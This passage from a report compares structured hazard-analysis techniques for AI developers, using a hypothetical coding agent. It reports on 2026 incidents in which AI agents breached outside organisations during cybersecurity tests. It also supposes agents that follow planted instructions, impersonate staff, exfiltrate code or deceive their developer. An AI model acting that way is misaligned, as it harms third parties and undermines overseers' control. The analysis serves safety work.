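Some of the evidence is about people in general and probably applies to staff at AI companies. People lose ideas while they wait for a turn to speak, and they rarely notice what a finished list leaves out. The results for particular techniques are less certain to apply, because each technique depends on assumptions about the system under study. FMEA, for example, depends on the assumptions that a team can divide the system into parts or steps and that the system will not change much before the team finishes the worksheet.

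### General-purpose use

Seven steps were enough to describe the work of a warfarin service, but there is no such list for a general-purpose model. The same model may draft a contract, advise a farmer and write software for a hospital, and its developer chose none of these tasks. Ziosi and colleagues say that developers therefore have to look beyond the uses they intend, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

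One reply is to analyse a deployment instead of the model. Nobody can write down everything Larkfield's model might do, but its team has already divided the coding agent's work into steps. Simon Mylius takes this approach in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Hazards also come from the filters, monitors and people around a model, and a team can analyse those. The approach works well for a company's own products but less well for a developer that sells access to its model, because customers connect the model to systems the developer has never seen.

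Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear power and aerospace engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold and estimate how likely it is. Their method begins with a classification of what a model can do, what it knows, what its surroundings let it do and which parts of society it could harm. An assessor takes each entry in turn and asks how it could lead to harm, both if the model performs well and if it performs badly. Under "knowledge of network security", Larkfield's team would consider whether a skilled agent could break into a customer's servers and whether an unskilled one could leave them open to attack. In a deeper assessment, the team also looks at pairs of entries, such as knowledge of network security and permission to install software.

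A team that works this way needs a good classification rather than a list of uses. Wisakanto and colleagues also concede that combinations of three or more entries are too numerous to work through, and recommend collecting threats that people already know about or can imagine. For those combinations, the method relies on much the same knowledge and imagination as expert review.

### New capabilities

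FMEA is already hard to apply to AI models because nobody can divide them into parts with known functions. Retraining a model also changes how it makes decisions. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

If a company updates its model between March and June, an FMEA worksheet from March may describe failures that the June model no longer has and omit new ones. An engineer's experience of the March model goes out of date in the same way, so the company has reason to repeat the search whichever method it uses.

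Some questions remain more useful than others when the model changes. For example, Larkfield's team can ask what would happen if the second engineer approved a bad change without reading it. The team doesn't need to know why the change is bad, because the engineer's review is supposed to catch it whether the agent made a mistake, followed an instruction that an outsider planted, or acted against the company on purpose.

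Such questions fail when a new capability makes a new kind of harm possible. Suppose the next version of the agent can imitate the head of infrastructure's writing well enough to send a convincing message in their name. No guide word on Larkfield's worksheet would lead the team to consider this, and no engineer has seen it happen. Open-ended testing is probably the best way to discover this ability, and the team can then add a question about it to the next assessment.

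### Few past incidents

Hospital researchers were able to check FMEA against three years of incident reports from one trust. AI developers have no comparable record of severe harm, so they have fewer case studies to learn from and little basis for estimating how likely a failure is.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, describe a similar shortage of failure data at a company with far more data overall. Google's site reliability engineers keep its services running and have long studied each outage to prevent others like it. But they work hard to prevent the failures that would supply the data, and past failures don't necessarily help anyone anticipate one that has never happened. Falzone and Treynor Sloss treat this as a reason to adopt STPA, because a team can diagram who controls what without waiting for an accident.

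So the shortage of incidents is a better argument against case studies than against structured techniques in general. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose between broad bands of odds, from about even to less than one in a trillion, because nobody has the data for anything more precise. The bands help a team estimate how likely the risks on its list are, but they don't help it find new ones.

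The shortage is a longer-lasting problem for validation. If Larkfield tries SWIFT one year and expert review the next, it will probably have no catastrophe in either year, so it won't learn which method would have foreseen one. Nobody can show that either structured techniques or expert review catches rare AI disasters.

### Short release cycles

Mylius argues that a team can reuse much of an STPA when the model changes, because the arrangement of people and controls around a model changes more slowly than the model. Otherwise, a technique that takes two months would be of little use for a model that the company replaces after six weeks. When Larkfield puts a new model into its coding agent, the approval rule and the safety committee stay the same, so the team needs to revisit only the entries that depend on what the model can do.

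Wisakanto and colleagues offer versions of their assessment ranging from a quick pass over broad groups of entries to a detailed study. They suggest that companies decide in advance what should trigger a new assessment, such as a major update or a newly discovered way to attack the model. Google's engineers have modified STPA for ordinary software development to make it quicker and more practical, according to the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

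Reusing a diagram also preserves its mistakes. If Larkfield's first diagram leaves out the suppliers whose software the agent installs, every later version will leave them out, and the analysis will look more established each time. An informal meeting doesn't start from the old diagram, so it has at least some chance of correcting the omission. Larkfield could get most of the benefit of both approaches by reusing its diagram for small updates and having people who haven't seen it draw a new one once a year.

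### Trials on AI systems

Mylius claims that STPA can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius did the analysis during a 2025 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, with a supervisor and comments from ten reviewers, including John Thomas, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. Mylius took the scenario from another team's published sketch of a safety case, in which an AI company lets an agent it does not fully trust do research and wants to stop confidential code from leaving the company.

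The analysis was selective because it was a demonstration. Mylius took one of 18 hazards, listed ways decisions around the agent could be unsafe, and traced four of them to their causes. The causes ranged from software bugs to conflicting priorities within the company, and a reader can connect each one to the harm it could lead to. This is good evidence that somebody can apply STPA to an AI agent.

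Mylius's study is weak evidence that STPA finds more than expert review does. It compared the method with what AI companies say in their safety frameworks, not with a list from an expert workshop. Nobody spent the same number of hours on the same scenario without STPA, and no independent judge decided whether the causes were new or whether a security engineer would have quickly named them. The two teams at the London clinic also show how much depends on who takes part, and here one person did the analysis, with the aim of showing what the method could do. Finally, a published scenario is simpler than a real company, and Mylius recommends a trial on a real system, with information from its developers.

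Mylius also proposes how an AI company could run a trial of STPA. One or two people would spend a few weeks learning the method, interview colleagues who know the system, and compare their results with the risks the company had already identified. The company would then judge the trial by the new dangers it revealed and the resources it took. This is a sensible first step, but it would show only what STPA adds. To compare the two approaches, the company would also have to count the risks on its existing list that STPA missed, keep the STPA analysts from seeing that list until they finished, and record how many hours each approach took. No AI developer appears to have published a comparison of structured and unstructured risk identification.

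Wisakanto and colleagues have gone further towards a usable tool by turning their method into a spreadsheet workbook, which was an early test version when they described it in 2025. Specialists in high-risk industries and risk assessment who reviewed the method liked its way of breaking scenarios into steps and asked for exercises to help assessors make consistent judgements. Their opinions are useful, but people can prefer a method that gives them no reliable advantage, as students did in Labunets's security experiments. Wisakanto and colleagues say the workbook could support future studies of how many hazards assessors cover, which is still an open question for their method too.

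### What a structured technique costs

The best-known figure for the time STPA takes comes from a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites from a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. They found defects in an existing service and judged that an analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would be an excellent result for the time spent, but it is the engineers' own estimate, made after the incidents. More recently, Falzone and Treynor Sloss said that each analysis takes weeks of engineers' time and that Google had found hundreds of scenarios, but they don't say how many its engineers would have found anyway.

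Google has kept paying for STPA, which is some evidence that people there find it worthwhile. USENIX's *STPA for Software Workshop* describes a Google engineer who has used such methods for five years. Google calls STPA a "paper and pencil method", so nearly all of the cost is staff time.

The table shows what several assessments required. They differ in scope, and some include scoring and planning remedies, so the number of risks is not a basis for ranking them.

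| Assessment | People | Time | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA pilot at Google | 2 engineers | Five months, part-time | Defects linked to at least four major incidents |
| STPA of a training programme on generative AI | 3 | About an hour a week for four months | Accurate but "not exhaustive", according to the slides |
| FMEA in a Finnish children's department | 3 to 6 per assessment | 2 to 4 hours per assessment | 59 failures in eight processes |
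| SWIFT at the London clinic | 5, plus facilitators | 2 hours | 61 risks |
| HFMEA at the London clinic | 5, plus facilitators | 6 hours | 72 risks |

*STPA for Program Management Burden or Boon* (2025), a set of slides, describes the training programme. The programme taught people about AI, but the analysis concerned how to run the programme. The analysis therefore shows what resources a small STPA requires, but little about whether STPA suits AI models.

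The Finnish study, *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. The researchers invited a university hospital's department for children and adolescents to propose topics for FMEA over six months in 2024. Staff proposed 19 topics but completed only eight assessments. Seven fell through because participants lacked time, three because the person in charge thought the assessment unnecessary, and one because the unit, though interested, couldn't think of a suitable process.

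The eight completed assessments took about 100 hours of staff time in total, calculated from the hours and the number of people in each. This includes the researcher who led every meeting but not the preparation. The staff who ran out of time would probably have needed an afternoon each. Large AI companies can easily spare 100 hours, or even the five months of the Google pilot. But the few people who understand a new model best are also the people trying to finish it, so they have to fit the assessment into their busiest weeks.

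How often an assessment is completed matters as much as the technique. Suppose a structured technique finds half of the risks in each system, but Larkfield completes it for only 8 of 19 systems. Larkfield will find about 21% of the risks overall. An hour's discussion among experts that finds only 30% of the risks would do better if it took place for every system. Using the technique for those 8 systems and the discussion for the other 11 would find about 38%. The 50% and 30% figures are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI.

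The managers who thought three assessments unnecessary may have been right, but nobody checked. At Larkfield, the person who has promised to launch the coding agent in March should probably not also decide whether it needs an assessment.

### Using language models to do the work

AI developers could save staff time by automating structured techniques. Mylius argues that these techniques are easier to automate than open discussion because they divide the work into small, well-defined tasks whose results people can check. Many researchers have explored this idea. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of research on language models in safety engineering, counts 29 papers on FMEA and 10 on STPA.

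*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several trials with mixed results. In one, 64% of a model's responses about hazards contained useful information. In another, between 19% and 37% of the HAZOP scenarios that four models produced made sense. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe decisions that ChatGPT-4 listed for an STPA. Developers have replaced that model several times since, so the error rates may well be lower now.

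Newer models can still differ. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports that the thoroughness of STPA varied more than threefold between models from five companies. In a separate analysis with Claude Opus 4.8, a program created a slot for every combination of decision-maker, decision and type of unsafe decision. The model filled all 156 slots and marked none as not applicable, and every entry had a link to a hazard. The program guaranteed most of this apparently complete coverage in advance, and any decision missing from its list had no slot.

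Accuracy may matter less than originality. Language models learn largely from published text, so they are likely to be better at repeating published hazards than at finding dangers that exist only in one company's systems. Siddique cites industry reports that describe the models' output as generic or lacking an expert's depth. Larkfield's model would probably suggest stolen weights and leaked passwords within seconds. But it would miss that approval requests for the agent's nightly updates go to a mailbox nobody reads, unless somebody gave it that information.

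A shared model can also hide gaps. If two Larkfield teams start from the same model's suggestions, their lists will overlap heavily, and a capture-recapture estimate of the risks they missed will be low even if many remain. Several developers could be falsely reassured in the same way if their risk registers look alike.

Siddique is mainly concerned with how a model's list of risks affects its readers. They tend to think in its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries instead of looking for others, and doubt any risk the model left out. Managers give them less time after seeing a draft appear in minutes. Siddique proposes that these effects multiply.

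For example, suppose an engineer working alone would find 50% of the risks and a model would find 40%. If they search separately, and their gaps are unrelated, they find 70% between them. If the engineer reads the model's list first, the result could be much worse. Siddique estimates that reviewers keep only 30% to 40% of their effort for their own search, so take 35%. Suppose the other effects reduce what remains by 20%, 20% and 10%. The engineer's chance of finding a given risk is then

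0.5 × 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 10%

and together they find about 46%, which is less than the engineer would have found alone.

This calculation shows only that a model's help could backfire. Siddique's figure of 30% to 40% is an estimate, and the other reductions are invented. In Labunets's exercise with air traffic professionals, people with security knowledge identified better threats when they had a catalogue to consult, so a ready-made list can help. But Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the model's abilities, and spotting a company's undocumented dangers may be that kind of work.

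The remedy takes little effort. Siddique describes having people finish their own analysis before they see the model's, either by working in parallel or by giving the model their list and asking what is missing. Larkfield's engineers could write their private lists first and then ask the model what they missed. They have a further reason to do this for misalignment risks, since a deceptive model would be a poor choice for listing the ways it might deceive its developer. Larkfield could use another company's model for that part, although the two models may miss similar risks.

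### The 2026 incidents as a check on coverage

Hospitals can check their lists of risks against incident reports, and in 2026 incidents involving AI developers' own agents made a similar check possible. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The check is whether the companies' published lists of risks had named this kind of event.

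OpenAI and Anthropic had named parts of what happened in the incidents. OpenAI's framework tracked cybersecurity, including the ability to break into computer systems, but none of its three categories was for tests that reached somebody else's systems. Anthropic's eight pathways, which had barely changed since 2025, include a model that copies itself to outside computers, but not one that attacks an unrelated organisation during a test. Anthropic had also excluded honest mistakes from that threat model. Someone comparing the lists with the incidents could therefore conclude that the developers had identified the hazard but missed the event, much like the partial matches between the two lists at the London clinic.

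A company's internal risk register may include risks that its published list omits, and a company that isolates its tests has evidently considered what an agent might do outside them. The failure may have been in checking that the isolation worked, as it was when Anthropic's filters against biological weapons turned out not to cover its contractors.

The explanations that followed were mostly about the tests and the agents. In its disclosure, Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. Neither explains why the possibility was missing from the published lists. One likely reason is that developers think of tests as the way to measure risks, so a team listing a model's dangers has little reason to include the test itself.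 The London teams similarly missed the risks that arose as patients moved between organisations, because their diagram covered only the clinic. In this respect, at least, the hospital evidence seems to apply to AI developers.

A structured technique could have prompted the right question. A HAZOP team that wrote down "the test cannot reach outside systems" would have had to ask what would happen if it could. An STPA team would also have asked how anyone would find out. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that how information gets back to the people in charge is often less well understood than the controls. They describe a 2021 outage at Google in which an automated system cut a critical service's computing resources because of wrong data. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a warning. Anthropic's earliest breach also went unnoticed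 for months.

It is easy to pick the right question after an accident, though, and an expert who had simply thought about the tests would have asked it too. A fairer comparison would use near misses that a developer has not made public. The developer could give two teams who have never heard of the near misses a description of the system as it was before they happened. One team would use a structured technique, the other would talk freely for the same number of hours, and the developer would count how many of the near misses each team lists.
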